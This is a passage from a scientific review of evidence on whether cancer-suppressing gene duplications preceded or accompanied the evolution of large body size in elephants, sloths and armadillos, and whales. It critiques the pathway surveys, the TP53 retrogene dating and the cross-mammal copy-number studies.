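Along the elephants' line of descent, the number of duplicated genes rises toward the present whether or not body size increased much. Some of that rise may reflect the loss of older duplicates, since most duplicates disappear in time and researchers can place a duplication on the Pseudoungulata branch only if enough of its descendants still have the extra copy. The branches also differ in length, and longer branches accumulate more duplications.

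The Pseudoungulata branch is weak evidence that growth came before defenses. Body mass rose 67-fold there, the largest proportional increase in the elephants' ancestry, and no cancer pathway was enriched, but nine genes are too few to test. At the background rate of 15%, a set of ten enriched pathways would include no cancer pathway about 20% of the time. The lineage may also have needed very little extra protection. If lifespan rose in step with mass, Nunney's formula makes a cancer that requires four mutations about 2,000 times more likely after this growth. In Nunney's colon example, a single extra suppressor gene offsets far more than that, and a survey of old duplicates could easily miss one gene.

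The Paenungulata branch narrowly passed the test. Four of its 22 pathways were cancer pathways, compared with about three expected from random lists. If the pathways were independent, chance alone would produce four or more about 31% of the time, and overlap between them makes such a result even less surprising. The specific genes that duplicated are more interesting evidence. They include STK11, a tumor suppressor that also helps regulate TP53, so at least one relevant duplication seems to have come before the next large increase in body size.

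Body mass increased 12-fold along the Tethytheria branch, from 25 kg to nearly 300 kg. The 83 gene duplications on this branch are associated with 29 cancer pathways, compared with eight or nine for random gene lists. Of all the branches, this one best fits the idea that cancer defenses and body size evolved together, but the duplications could all have happened before the size increase or all after it.

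The Tethytheria branch, shared by elephants and sea cows, is also uncertain. *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* (Bowman and Lynch, 2024 preprint) draws hyraxes, sea cows and elephants as splitting at a single point on the tree, because most genes cannot show which two are most closely related. If the three lineages separated at nearly the same time, the branch was very short. Some duplicates that manatees and elephants share might then have arisen earlier, before the 12-fold growth, and been lost in hyraxes.

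Tumor suppressor genes may have duplicated in some small lineages as well as large ones. The branch of the common ancestor of tenrecs and golden moles had 10 cancer pathways, compared with about four expected from random lists, though its living descendants in the survey weigh around 100 grams. If those duplicates are real, something other than large size made them spread. The rock hyrax had only one cancer pathway out of 35, as expected for a small lineage if these genes duplicated only as bodies grew.

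That result weakens the link between duplication and growth in body size, but it doesn't show that the elephants' own defenses came first. Tenrecs and golden moles gained their duplicates after their ancestors had separated from those of elephants, so these duplicates could not have protected the elephants' ancestors as they became large. The best evidence for defenses in small ancestors would come from the branch shared by all Afrotherians, but the table has no row for that branch.

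### The branch that hides most of the elephants' growth

The Proboscidea row combines figures from two mismatched trees, which makes it look as if a burst of duplication, involving 157 genes, came with only a 39% increase in body mass. The body-mass tree includes fossil species, so it can be used to estimate the mass of very early proboscideans. The gene-copy tree includes only species with sequenced genomes, among which the mastodon is the most distant proboscidean relative of living elephants.

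On the gene tree, the Proboscidea branch runs from the ancestor shared with sea cows to the ancestor shared by mastodons and elephants. The survey estimates their masses at 297 kg and 4,114 kg. Mass thus rose about 14-fold over the period in which the 157 genes duplicated, and the ×1.39 increase covers only the start of that period. Bowman and Lynch estimate that the stem lineage of elephants lasted about 53 million years, and the mastodon genome separates off only the later part. The genomes would look the same whether a gene duplicated in a 400 kg animal or a four-ton one.

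Some of these duplications are probably older than the proboscidean branch. Vazquez and Lynch list 16 notable genes, including TP53, LIF and STK11, as duplicated only in proboscideans, but their gene-by-gene appendix lists extra manatee copies of at least seven of them. For example, they found as many copies of CD14 and BUB3 in the manatee as in the elephant. Unless sea cows duplicated the same genes independently, those copies date back to a common ancestor of 300 kg or less, before elephants' ancestors became gigantic.

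The mismatch between the trees may also explain an inconsistency in the paper. The text gives a 2.69-fold increase in mass for Elephantimorpha, the group of mastodons and elephants, but growth from 413 kg to 4,114 kg is tenfold. The 2.69-fold figure would be correct for the last step alone if a fossil lineage split off when the animals weighed about 1,500 kg. The mismatch may also explain the 1.6-fold increase given for the rock hyrax, whose lineage shrank roughly eightfold from the 25 kg ancestor of Paenungulata to a living hyrax of about 3 kg.

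Other discrepancies look like errors. The paper gives Proboscidea a 1.39-fold increase in one passage and a 1.06-fold increase in another, and the second passage pairs that increase with the change in cancer risk for Elephantimorpha. The paper also gives the same 67.36-fold increase for Pseudoungulata, the aardvark and *Titanohyrax*, an extinct giant hyrax. Its estimated mass for the first Afrotherian, 0.26 kg, falls outside its own 95% range of 0.31 to 3.01 kg. These apparent errors don't affect the counts of duplicated genes, but the reconstructed masses are a safer guide to growth than the multipliers.

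### Why the calculated fall in cancer risk adds nothing

Vazquez and Lynch also report large reductions in cancer risk on the branches where bodies grew. They calculate these reductions from K, which for an extinct animal depends only on estimated mass, so the reductions are not a third line of evidence beside mass and gene copies.

The published figures show how completely. The table below expresses both changes in doublings, so a value of 3 means an eightfold increase.

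| Branch | Doublings of mass | Doublings of K | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoungulata | 6.07 | 13.37 | 2.2 |
| Paenungulata | 0.54 | 1.17 | 2.2 |
| Tethytheria | 3.56 | 7.84 | 2.2 |
| Proboscidea | 0.48 | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| Elephantimorpha | 1.43 | 3.14 | 2.2 |

The constant ratio of 2.2 implies that the predicted lifespans rise with the 0.2 power of mass. Substituting that into the formula for K gives

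K ≈ D × (D^0.2)⁶ = D^2.2

Each doubling of mass therefore raises K about 4.6-fold on every branch, whatever happened to the animals' genes or tumors.

Vazquez and Lynch assume that about 5% of animals get cancer in every species, so they count each rise in K as an equal fall in susceptibility. By this method, susceptibility fell more than 10,000-fold on the Pseudoungulata branch, although the survey found no enriched cancer pathway there. One peer reviewer asked for a clearer statement that these risks were predicted, not measured.

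### How genome quality distorts the pattern

The small Afrotherians in the survey tend to have poorer genome assemblies, which can create false duplicates. Between 13% and 24% of genes appeared to have duplicated in the species outside Pseudoungulata, compared with 3% to 8% in those within it. Copy numbers correlated with measures of assembly quality, most strongly in the Cape golden mole and the Cape elephant shrew. Vazquez and Lynch write that they excluded these two species from the pathway analysis for that reason, yet their table of results includes both, with 1,591 and 2,103 duplicated genes. The University at Buffalo press release *How elephants evolved to become big and cancer-resistant* (2021) names the same two animals as examples of small species with extra tumor suppressor genes.

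The Afrosicorida result depends on one of them, the golden mole, because the survey's only other member of that group is a tenrec. Errors could account for all 79 of the group's duplicates. If independent errors made 13% of genes look duplicated in each genome, both genomes would show the same false duplicate for about 1.7% of genes, or some 300 of the 18,011. Random errors would not favor cancer genes, though, so they don't readily explain why 37% of the enriched pathways related to cancer. Errors concentrated in certain kinds of genes might, since long genes are more likely to be broken up in a poor assembly. A better golden mole genome would probably show whether the duplicates are real.

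Gaps in ancient genomes hide real duplicates. The branches leading to the mastodon, the woolly mammoth and the straight-tusked elephant had no enriched cancer pathways, even though the straight-tusked elephant reached about 14 tons. The branch leading to the African savanna elephant had 100 duplicated genes, and 53% of its enriched pathways were related to cancer, the second-highest share in the survey.

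If the duplications that look recent really are recent, elephants went on adding tumor suppressor genes after they had become large, since their bodies did not grow on this last branch. More likely, gaps in the ancient genomes make older duplications look recent. One of the reviewers suggested that elephants might gain and lose duplicates so quickly that every species has some, but each has different ones. In that case, the copies in living elephants would reveal little about which defenses their ancestors had while evolving larger bodies.

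The same reviewer doubted that the survey contains more than one independent observation of large size. Fossils show that sea cows, elephants and some hyraxes each became huge separately, but no genome is available for any giant hyrax. The remaining large species, the manatee and the proboscideans, all descend from the Tethytheria branch. Statistically, their size and their duplicates could count as one increase in mass that coincided with one set of duplications.

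### Dead copies

A duplicated gene can protect an animal only if it functions. Another reviewer asked for a check on whether the notable duplicates could still produce proteins, and the published paper includes one for the 16 genes on its proboscidean list. All the copies of CD14 are well preserved, as are the elephant copies of SOD1, which helps protect cells from oxidative damage. But seven of the elephant's nine copies of MAD2L1 and nine of its 11 copies of CNOT11 contain premature stop signals. The two extra copies of CASP9, a gene involved in cell death, preserve a stretch of only 47 amino acids.

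Gene copies that look broken from their sequence alone can still function. LIF6, the LIF duplicate that makes elephant cells more sensitive to DNA damage, lacks the original gene's first section and usual starting point, but cells begin reading it further along and make a working protein. In people, a damaged copy of the tumor suppressor gene PTEN produces no protein, but its RNA binds small molecules that would otherwise suppress the original gene.

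Vazquez and Lynch could check gene activity in only three species: the savanna elephant, the manatee and the armadillo. Many of the duplicates in those animals were active, but that doesn't prove they function, because cells also transcribe some nonfunctional genes. No suitable data existed for the hyrax, aardvark, tenrec, golden mole or elephant shrew. The claim that tumor suppressor duplication is pervasive in small Afrotherians therefore rests on copies that nobody has shown to be active, and the survey didn't test whether any of them prevents cancer.

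### Which order the survey supports

Vazquez and Lynch describe the order of events in several ways. In their introduction, they state that tumor suppressor duplication preceded the evolution of exceptionally large species. In the discussion, they write that duplication and growth "were not necessarily coincident." In the section on limitations, they write that duplication lowered cancer risk "either prior to or coincident with" increasing size, and the press release also leaves the order open. A year later, *Parallel evolution of reduced cancer risk and tumor suppressor duplications in Xenarthra* summarized the same work in its abstract as showing reduced risk "coincident with" pervasive duplication.

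The data support the broader wordings, but the narrower claim that duplication came first is defensible for one period of growth. By the time the elephants' ancestors weighed about 300 kg, they had 120 of the duplicated genes found in the survey: 9 from Pseudoungulata, 28 from Paenungulata and 83 from Tethytheria. These duplicates existed before the growth from 300 kg to four tons, and the Tethytheria set contains the survey's largest excess of cancer pathways. Sea cows also inherited these duplicates, and one sea cow lineage later produced Steller's sea cow, which weighed at least eight tons. If the copies worked, both lineages had some of their defenses against cancer before they became gigantic.

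The evidence that gene duplication preceded growth is much weaker for the earlier increase from 25 to 300 kg. Only 37 genes duplicated on older branches, and the number of cancer pathways among them could easily be due to chance. The 83 genes that duplicated during that growth may have spread because larger animals had begun to get more cancer. These duplications would then have evolved with one increase in size but before the next, as Nunney's model predicts when a lineage gains protection by adding whole genes.

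In the press release, Lynch suggests that elephants' many extra gene copies "all contribute probably a little bit to cancer resistance." If so, no single duplication made large size possible, and defenses could have accumulated gradually throughout the increase in body size. If one or two genes provided nearly all the protection, whether it came before large size would depend on when those genes duplicated, and the count of 157 others would be irrelevant. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities because it gives every duplicate equal weight.

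If tumor suppressors expanded before bodies grew larger, the growth would be harder to explain, because many suppressors restrain cell division and a larger body needs more of it. An announcement for a talk in The Evolution and Medicine Review's *Club EvMed* calls it a new paradox that bodies could expand under stronger genetic limits on growth. Suppressors that act only after DNA damage, as in the super p53 mice, would avoid much of this conflict.

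### Changes in genes that did not duplicate

Gene duplication can strengthen defenses against cancer, but so can changes to an existing gene that alter how its protein works. Counting gene copies would not detect these changes. Bowman and Lynch looked for them in 13,310 genes, using sequences from 261 mammals. Their method compares mutations that alter a protein with silent mutations, which leave it the same and show how fast a gene changes without selection. If protein-altering mutations have accumulated faster than silent ones at some sites, selection probably favored them.

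Two versions of this test flagged 393 and 427 genes in the elephant lineage, with 324 in common, for a total of 496. Another 660 genes showed signs of rapid evolution that were not statistically significant. The two sets included several genes known to help prevent cancer, such as APC, which restrains colorectal tumors, and POLD1, which helps cells copy DNA accurately. When Bowman and Lynch tested pathways they had chosen in advance, they found an excess of genes involved in cell death, DNA repair and control of cell division. An open search across all biological processes produced much less. Among the genes with significant evidence of selection, its only distinct result was the regulation of EGFR, a growth signal that drives many cancers.

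The list of 496 genes surely includes mistakes. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of genes would produce about 665 hits from 13,310 genes, more than Bowman and Lynch found. They describe their tests as conservative, so the true error rate should be lower, but their results agree poorly with other studies. Lynch's earlier scan of the same sequences flagged 674 genes, but only 215 remained when one of the two tests allowed for variation in the silent mutation rate. The new analysis confirmed only one of the 67 fast-changing genes that an older study by Goodman and colleagues had found.

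Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Chromosome-level Asian elephant genome assembly*, assembled the Asian elephant's DNA into 28 chromosomes, with far fewer gaps than an earlier version. They identified 618 genes under positive selection in the common ancestry of Asian and African elephants. Bowman and Lynch had tested 492 of these genes and found evidence of selection in 32. About 18 would be expected by chance, so the two lists overlap only a little more than unrelated lists would.

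Li and colleagues tested one of their candidates in the laboratory. Both elephant species have an unusual amino acid at one position in a protein called CDR2L. Human lung cancer cells that made the elephant version migrated less than control cells, and changing that amino acid back weakened the effect. Reduced migration might limit the spread of a tumor, but it doesn't show that the change stops tumors from forming, or that selection favored it for that reason.

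Using the new genome, Li and colleagues also found that 318 gene families had expanded on the branch leading to living elephants and one had shrunk. A further 251 had expanded in the Asian elephant alone, including families involved in DNA repair and cell death. The Asian and African lineages separated only about seven to nine million years ago, so expansions would have to be several times more frequent per million years on the Asian elephant's branch than on the much longer one before it. Perhaps older expansions have since disappeared, or the new assembly captured copies that the African elephant assembly lacks.

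None of these results show whether the genetic changes came before or after an increase in body size. The comparison by Li and colleagues included neither manatees nor extinct proboscideans, so its ancestral elephant branch begins at the split from hyraxes and covers all the increase in size since then. Bowman and Lynch compared the savanna elephant with the reconstructed ancestor of elephants, sea cows and hyraxes. By the earlier survey's estimates, that ancestor weighed about 25 kg and the living elephant weighs up to 4,800 kg, so mass increased up to 190-fold along a single branch.

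## Genome surveys of sloths, whales and other mammals

Afrotheria may be only one case of a lineage evolving both large size and extra tumor suppressor genes, so further cases have to come from mammals that became large separately. Whales and Xenarthra (sloths, anteaters and armadillos) are two such groups. Biologists have also compared dozens of mammal species to see whether larger ones generally have more copies of tumor suppressor genes.

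### Extra genes in the ancestors of sloths and armadillos

Living xenarthrans are modest in size. Armadillos weigh between 120 grams and 33 kg, and tree sloths about 5 kg. Their extinct relatives include the ground sloth *Megatherium*, which weighed nearly four tons, and *Glyptodon*, an armored relative of armadillos that weighed more than 800 kg.

In *Parallel evolution of reduced cancer risk and tumor suppressor duplications in Xenarthra*, Vazquez, Pena and colleagues searched the genomes of three sloths, two anteaters and three armadillos for duplicated genes, largely by the method of the Afrotherian survey. Nearly all the duplicates they found fell on three stem lineages:

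| Branch | Giant descendants | Duplicated genes | Enriched pathways | Related to cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenarthra (the whole group) | Ground sloths, glyptodonts | 149 | 92 | 26 (28%) |
| Pilosa (sloths and anteaters) | Ground sloths | 147 | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| Cingulata (armadillos) | Glyptodonts | 139 | 1 | 0 |

In the Afrotherian survey's random gene lists, about 15% of enriched pathways were related to cancer. At that rate, the Xenarthra branch would have about 14 cancer pathways and the Pilosa branch about two, but both have clearly more. The cancer pathways on the older Xenarthra branch include programmed cell death and the control of p53 breakdown, while those on the Pilosa branch involve the cell cycle.

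These duplicates are much older than the giants. Armadillos split from sloths and anteaters more than 60 million years ago, while *Megatherium* lived within the last few million years. Vazquez, Pena and colleagues conclude that the duplications came before large bodies and may have allowed them to evolve, but in their abstract they write that reduced cancer risk in the two stem lineages "coincided" with the duplications. The two statements are compatible because the team calculated risk from reconstructed body mass, using K ≈ Dt⁶, and some growth took place on the stem branches, before the later growth to gigantic size. The pattern is similar in the ancestry of elephants.

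Unneeded gene duplicates decay, so the stem duplicates could have protected *Megatherium* only if they had benefited much smaller animals for tens of millions of years.

The same paper extends its conclusion to Afrotheria, citing a burst of tumor suppressor duplication in the small ancestor of hyraxes, sea cows and elephants. Vazquez and Lynch's earlier count hardly supports this, because that branch had barely more cancer pathways than random lists would produce.

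### The armadillo exception

The 139 genes duplicated on the stem of the armadillo lineage show no sign of a link to cancer, and the only pathway enriched among them was cholesterol production. This lineage produced the giant glyptodonts, so a lineage could evolve giants without first gaining a large set of tumor suppressor duplicates on its stem.

This is weaker evidence against the defenses-first account than it seems, because glyptodonts also inherited the 149 older duplicates from the common ancestor of all xenarthrans and may have needed few others. In Nunney's colon example, one extra suppressor gene offsets roughly a hundredfold increase in mass, such as from 8 kg to 800 kg, and a pathway test could easily miss a single gene. Glyptodonts might also have gained other defenses as they grew, which can't be detected in the genomes of living armadillos.

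Living armadillos have a lower cancer rate than sloths or anteaters, which have the additional set of cell-cycle duplicates. Vazquez, Pena and colleagues compiled records of tumors in 2 of 333 armadillos and 7 of 311 sloths and anteaters. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten, so armadillos may not be better protected. But these figures give no evidence that the extra duplicates on the Pilosa branch reduced cancer.

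### A lenient threshold and missing genomes

The pathway results also depend on a generous statistical cutoff. Testing hundreds of pathways will produce some false results, and researchers limit these by setting a false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those they accept. Vazquez, Pena and colleagues set it at 0.25, so as many as 23 of the 92 pathways on the Xenarthra branch could be false. Four pathways they highlight, all involving p53, cell death or damaged DNA, had adjusted values between 0.11 and 0.20, which would not pass the more common cutoff of 0.05.

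The cutoff alone probably does not explain the excess of cancer pathways. False results should favor cancer no more than random lists do, so 23 of them would include only three or four cancer pathways. A more serious weakness is that each result depends on very few genes. In one highlighted pathway, which blocks the copying of damaged DNA, duplicates were 15 times as common as expected (p = 0.007), about what two duplicated genes would produce. By the same reasoning, the results for the cell self-destruction and p53 breakdown pathways come from about three genes each, and the two pathways may share some of them.

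The search method may also have exaggerated how strongly duplications cluster on the stem branches. Only two of the eight genomes, those of the nine-banded armadillo and Hoffmann's two-toed sloth, were of high quality. The team listed the duplicates in these two and then searched for them in the other six. This approach cannot find later duplications that exist only in other lineages, such as anteaters.

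The largest gap in the survey is extinct giants. Researchers have recovered mitochondrial DNA, a small set of genes separate from the nuclear genome, from 12 extinct xenarthrans, but the survey had no nuclear genome from any of them. In a public review of the Xenarthra paper, one reviewer wrote that the data cannot yet show whether large size or the duplications came first, and suggested trying to recover genomes from the soft tissue of giant ground sloths. That objection is too broad, because any duplicate that sloths and anteaters inherited from their common ancestor must be older than the giant ground sloth *Megatherium*. A ground sloth genome would show whether giant sloths kept those copies and whether they gained more. If they had many tumor suppressor duplicates that tree sloths lack, much of their defense against cancer could have evolved during or after their increase in body size.

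### What sloth and armadillo cells do

Cell experiments can reveal old defenses even when the genes that produce them are unknown. Vazquez, Pena and colleagues exposed skin cells from 11 species to mitomycin C, a drug that damages DNA, and measured how readily the cells destroyed themselves. Elephant cells responded most strongly. Cells from an armadillo, an anteater and a sloth came next, responding more strongly and at lower doses than cells from a hyrax, an aardvark, a human, a bat, a chicken and a turtle.

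Since all three xenarthran groups share this response, the simplest explanation is that they inherited it from their common ancestor. This is better evidence for early defenses than the pathway counts, because it concerns what cells do. However, the team used one cell type from one individual of each species and did not test whether the duplicated genes cause the response. Switching off the extra copies in armadillo cells would test this directly.

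Sloth cells also divide very slowly. In culture, they took about 65 hours longer to double in number than cells from other mammals, and cells from Hoffmann's two-toed sloth took 103 hours. Slow division could give cells more time to repair DNA. The duplicated cell-cycle genes on the Pilosa branch probably didn't cause it, because anteaters inherited the same genes and their cells double in an ordinary 40 to 46 hours or so. Slow division more likely evolved in sloths alone, perhaps together with their slow metabolism. Living sloths also come from a lineage with many large members. The two-toed sloth belongs to a group whose average mass, including extinct species, was 236 kg, so a defense found only in sloths could be left over from larger ancestors.

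Armadillos are more informative because living species do not descend from glyptodonts, so any cancer resistance they have is unlikely to be left over from the glyptodonts' large size. Vazquez, Pena and colleagues found tumors in 9 of 644 xenarthrans (1.4%), compared with an average of about 17.6% across other placental mammals. They found tumors in 2 of 275 nine-banded armadillos.

Much of the armadillo evidence comes from a leprosy research colony, where 153 pathology reports from 2010 to 2020 recorded no tumors. However, about 60% of the colony's armadillos carried leprosy bacteria, and staff killed infected animals to collect tissue, so many would have died before the ages at which cancer becomes common. An earlier study outside the colony found tumors in 2 of 69 nine-banded armadillos, or 2.9%, a low rate, but with so few animals the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The sloth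 evidence is weaker still, because finding tumors in 2 of 23 Linnaeus's two-toed sloths is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 28%.

### Defenses at several stages of whale evolution

Whales returned to the sea about 50 million years ago, but the largest species are recent. Tollis, Robbins and colleagues (2019), in *Return to the Sea, Get Huge, Beat Cancer*, cite evidence that filter-feeding baleen whales became gigantic during the Pliocene and Pleistocene, roughly the last five million years, when rising currents made the oceans richer in food. A change shared by all baleen whales should therefore be older than their gigantism.

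Two studies looked for such changes by testing each branch for genes under positive selection. The humpback study by Tollis, Robbins and colleagues tested genes of all kinds. Tejada-Martinez, de Magalhães and Opazo (2021), in *Positive selection and gene duplications in tumour suppressor genes reveal clues*, tested only tumor suppressors.

| Branch | Selected genes of all kinds | Selected genes among 362 tumor suppressors |
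|---|---|---|
| Ancestor of all living whales | 54 | 1 |
| Ancestor of toothed whales | 12 | 0 |
| Ancestor of baleen whales | 84 | 6 |
| Ancestor of minke and humpback whales | 74 | Not tested |
| Humpback whale alone | 212 | Not tested |

The humpback study dates the common ancestor of living baleen whales to between 9 and 26 million years ago. The six tumor suppressors under selection on the branch leading to that ancestor therefore changed before the whales' increase in body size over the last five million years. The ancestor was probably already much heavier than its land-dwelling ancestors, so these changes came before gigantism but not necessarily before large size.

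Selection then continued in the humpback's own lineage. Of the 212 genes selected there, 33 are mutated in human cancers. The only process significantly overrepresented among the 212 was control of the cell-cycle checkpoints, which stop cells from dividing if their DNA is damaged. Humpbacks weigh up to four times as much as common minke whales, from which they separated 4 to 22 million years ago, so some of this selection may have accompanied an increase in body size. The branch is too long to show whether the two coincided, and errors in a single draft genome can look like changes unique to that species.

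Gene duplications show a similar pattern. The humpback study found that all 11 whale genomes it examined, including those of dolphins, had a duplicated stretch containing PDCD5, a gene that becomes more active when cells self-destruct. This suggests that the duplication is at least 29 million years old. It could be much older, since other mammals also have extra PDCD5 copies, and it may have no function, since the extra copies in humans don't work. Other duplicates occur in only some whales. UVRAG, a tumor suppressor, lies in duplicated DNA in sperm, bowhead and North Atlantic right whales, while the humpback has its own duplicates of three genes that promote or affect cell death. These differences suggest that whales' defenses against cancer kept evolving after their lineages separated.

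Tejada-Martinez and colleagues also estimated how quickly whales gained and lost copies of tumor suppressor genes. The rate was 0.00022 per gene per million years on the branch leading to all living whales and 0.0019 in baleen whales, almost nine times as fast. The growth from land mammal to early whale thus seems to have involved little change in copy number. The baleen changes are harder to date because one rate covers the group's whole history. The rate also combines gains and losses, and it is based on only two genomes. One of these, from the bowhead whale, came from a separate genome project and had the most duplicates in the study, so differences in how the projects identified genes might explain part of the higher rate.

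*A phylogenetic review of cancer resistance highlights evolutionary solutions to Peto’s Paradox* reports that giant whale genomes have shown no TP53 duplications like those in elephants. The humpback may have one extra copy. Tollis, Robbins and colleagues found four versions of the TP53 sequence in one sample, and an animal with a single TP53 gene can have only two. The versions differed at just two positions, and the team considered it unresolved whether the humpback has a second copy.

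Different whales may not have relied on the same genes either. *The genome of the pygmy right whale illuminates the evolution of rorquals* compared 1,266 genes in three pairs of large and small baleen whales. Of these, 210 had an excess of protein-altering changes in at least one pair, but only six had an excess in all three. Chance would produce less than one such gene if the pairs were independent. However, the six might simply evolve quickly in all whales, and comparing two species does not show which one changed.

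Many of these genes could have changed for reasons unrelated to body size. *A phylogenomic analysis of the role and timing of molecular adaptation* found at least 12 DNA-repair or cancer-suppression genes under selection in the baleen lineage and suggested sunlight as one possible cause, since whales expose their skin when they surface. One of the six tumor suppressors in the baleen ancestor also affects hair, which whales have largely lost. Other functions like these could explain how a cancer defense spread before large size made it necessary.

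A defense against cancer might also evolve with body size because one gene influences both. *The molecular evolution of genes previously associated with large sizes* identifies four genes that probably contributed to whale gigantism. Two of them, GHSR and IGFBP7, also help control the cell cycle, so changes that made whales larger may also have limited the resulting cancer risk, though this is still only a hypothesis.

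### Copy number across many mammals

Three surveys have found that large species don't have more tumor suppressor copies than small ones, as they should if lineages regularly gained copies as they grew. One, *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling* (Caulin, Graham and colleagues, 2015), found that the number of tumor suppressor genes did not rise with body mass or lifespan. Another, *The evolution of human cancer gene duplications across mammals* (Tollis, Schneider-Utaka and Maley, 2020), counted copies of 548 cancer genes in 63 species and found that copy number correlated with lifespan but not with body size, and that the tiny naked mole-rat had the most copies.

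In the largest survey, *Variable Gene Copy Number in Cancer-Related Pathways Is Associated With Cancer Prevalence*, Matthews, Nikoonejad Fard and colleagues (2025) sorted the protein-coding genes of 94 mammals into 29,648 groups of related genes. They found no group whose copy number was associated with body size, lifespan or the share of animals with tumors. Testing so many groups requires a strict statistical correction, so they could have missed weak effects in individual genes. They also added up the copies within sets of related genes, including known tumor suppressors, and found no set whose total was associated with size or lifespan.

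In 15 gene groups, extra copies were associated with a lower malignancy rate, the share of tumors that are cancerous. One of these groups contains TUSC3, a candidate tumor suppressor. These genes might affect whether a tumor becomes dangerous without affecting how often tumors begin. For many species, though, the cancer figures came from only tens of animals.

The surveys' findings on lifespan differ partly because researchers counted different kinds of gene copies. Matthews and colleagues included only protein-coding genes, while earlier studies also counted retrogenes and damaged copies. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53 by the broader count, but a count of protein-coding genes would exclude most of them. The broader count includes damaged copies that still function, such as some elephant retrogenes, but also many that do nothing.

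In the 2020 survey, species with more tumor suppressor copies also had more copies of oncogenes, which promote cancer when overactive. Tollis, Schneider-Utaka and Maley suggest that mammals keep the two kinds of gene in balance. Differences in genome quality may also contribute to the correlation, because an assembly that misses or splits genes would shift both counts in the same direction. Matthews and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding 11 poor genomes and adjusting for the total number of proteins identified in each species.

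The surveys conflict less with the elephant and sloth studies than they seem to, because a correlation across mammals requires many lineages to have used the same solution. Elephants have extra copies of TP53, while whales have changes in the proteins that existing genes encode. The capybara and the beaver shut down telomerase in most of their tissues, which need not change the number of genes. A lower mutation rate would not show up in a gene count either. Caulin and colleagues calculated that a two- to threefold reduction could lower a whale's risk of colorectal cancer to a human's, even though the whale has 1,000 times as many cells. Even a lineage that did rely on duplication might need only one or two more genes, too few to notice in a count of 548.

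The lack of correlation between copy number and body size is evidence against the idea that mammals in general gained suppressor copies steadily as they evolved larger bodies, but not against early duplication. If a gene duplicated in a small ancestor, its large and small descendants would both inherit the extra copy, as sloths and armadillos seem to have done, and copy number would not correlate with their present size. The correlation would also be absent if most duplicates had no effect on cancer.

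A correlation between lifespan and the number of tumor-suppressor gene copies would help explain why duplicates spread in small animals, since a longer life favors stronger defenses against cancer at any body size. The 2020 survey found this correlation, most strongly for genes that suppress both inherited cancers and those that arise during life. Matthews and colleagues held body size constant and found no correlation with lifespan among protein-coding genes. The lifespan explanation for early duplicates therefore depends largely on copies that may not make a working protein.

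## Dating the extra TP53 copies in the elephant lineage

A survey of whole genomes can assign a duplication to a branch of the family tree, but not to a point within that branch. This is too coarse for elephants, whose ancestors gained most of their body size along one branch that lasted about 35 million years. The gene TP53 can be dated more finely. Its protein, p53, stops damaged cells from dividing or makes them destroy themselves. The African elephant has the original gene and 19 retrogenes of TP53, and the sequence differences among those 19 copies can date 18 duplications, which a simple count would not separate in time.

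Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016), in *TP53 copy number expansion*, used these differences to compare the history of the copies with that of body size. They reasoned that if the copies helped elephants become large, they must have multiplied before or during the growth. Copies that multiplied after large bodies evolved but before African and Asian elephants split, about eight million years ago, would have come too late to have contributed.

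### One retrogene, copied many times

All 19 retrogenes descend from one original, which formed when an enzyme copied TP53's RNA back into DNA. That retrogene then multiplied whenever the chromosome segment around it duplicated. The long stretches of DNA around the 19 retrogenes are more than 80% similar to each other and contain the same mobile elements, which are sequences that can copy themselves around the genome. These surroundings would differ if each retrogene had been copied from RNA separately.

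Hyraxes and manatees each have one TP53 retrogene, which groups with the elephant retrogenes in a tree of the sequences, so the common ancestor of the three groups must already have had it. Sulak and colleagues dated its origin to about 64 million years ago (62.3 to 66.2 million). No further copy became established for about 25 million years. The gene family then expanded rapidly after about 40 million years ago (30.8 to 48.6 million). The team compared the number of copies with published body sizes of fossil proboscideans and found that the two increased together.

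Nunney cites the same study as giving a much shorter gap of about 10 million years before the second copy. The published dates fit the longer gap better. The time from 64 to 40 million years ago is 24 million years, and the date range for the expansion allows a gap of 15 to 33 million years. Nunney shows no calculation for the shorter figure, but it may come from counting from the origin of the elephant lineage, about 60 million years ago, to the older end of that date range, which gives roughly 11 million years.

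### How firm the dates are

The retrogene's date of 64 million years is partly an assumption. Sulak and colleagues set their time scale with five published dates, one of which put the common ancestor of elephants, sea cows and hyraxes at 64.2 million years ago, give or take a million. The retrogene must be at least as old as that ancestor, so its estimated age largely repeats the published date. Puttick and Thomas's estimates for the same ancestor ranged from 62 to 99 million years, depending on how they used fossils.

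The estimated date of the expansion relies more on the sequences themselves. It could be too recent, because near-identical copies can overwrite one another and because mutations accumulate more slowly in larger animals. The dating model let the mutation rate vary between branches, which at least partly accounts for the slower mutation.

Sulak and colleagues' estimate that the American mastodon had three to eight TP53 retrogenes is best read as describing the ancestor that mastodons and elephants shared. The comparable figures were 12 to 17 for the Asian elephant and about 14 for two species of mammoth, and they took the difference as a sign that early proboscideans had fewer copies. But they had only 518,925 fragments of mastodon DNA to search, and three of those matched a TP53 retrogene. The upper figure of eight comes from the elephant gene tree and is the number of copies that should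 already have existed when the mastodon and elephant lineages separated, about 25 million years ago. The method could not detect copies that the mastodon lineage gained later, and the mastodon they studied lived only 50,000 to 130,000 years ago.

### When elephant cells became more sensitive

An extra TP53 copy could sit in the genome for millions of years before it had any effect, so when it began to have one matters more than when it arose. Sulak and colleagues looked for an effect in skin cells from African and Asian elephants, a rock hyrax, an aardvark and a three-banded armadillo. They damaged the cells' DNA with ultraviolet light or one of two drugs, then measured p53 activity and cell death. Elephant cells generally activated p53 at lower doses than the other species' cells, and more of them underwent apoptosis.

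Cells from both elephant species had the heightened response, but cells from the hyrax, which has the original retrogene and none of the later ones, did not. The simplest explanation is that the response evolved after the elephant and hyrax lineages separated about 60 million years ago and before African and Asian elephants separated about eight million years ago. The elephant lineage's entire increase in body size falls within that period. Manatee cells would have narrowed the range, but the team did not test any.

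Two further experiments linked the response to the retrogenes. When the team suppressed the retrogenes' RNA in elephant cells, p53 responded less to DNA damage. When they put retrogene 12 into mouse cells, p53 responded much more strongly and cell death increased modestly. Other genes probably contribute too. Bowman and Lynch found that selection or rapid evolution had changed several elephant genes that carry out cell death, including CASP8 and APAF1.

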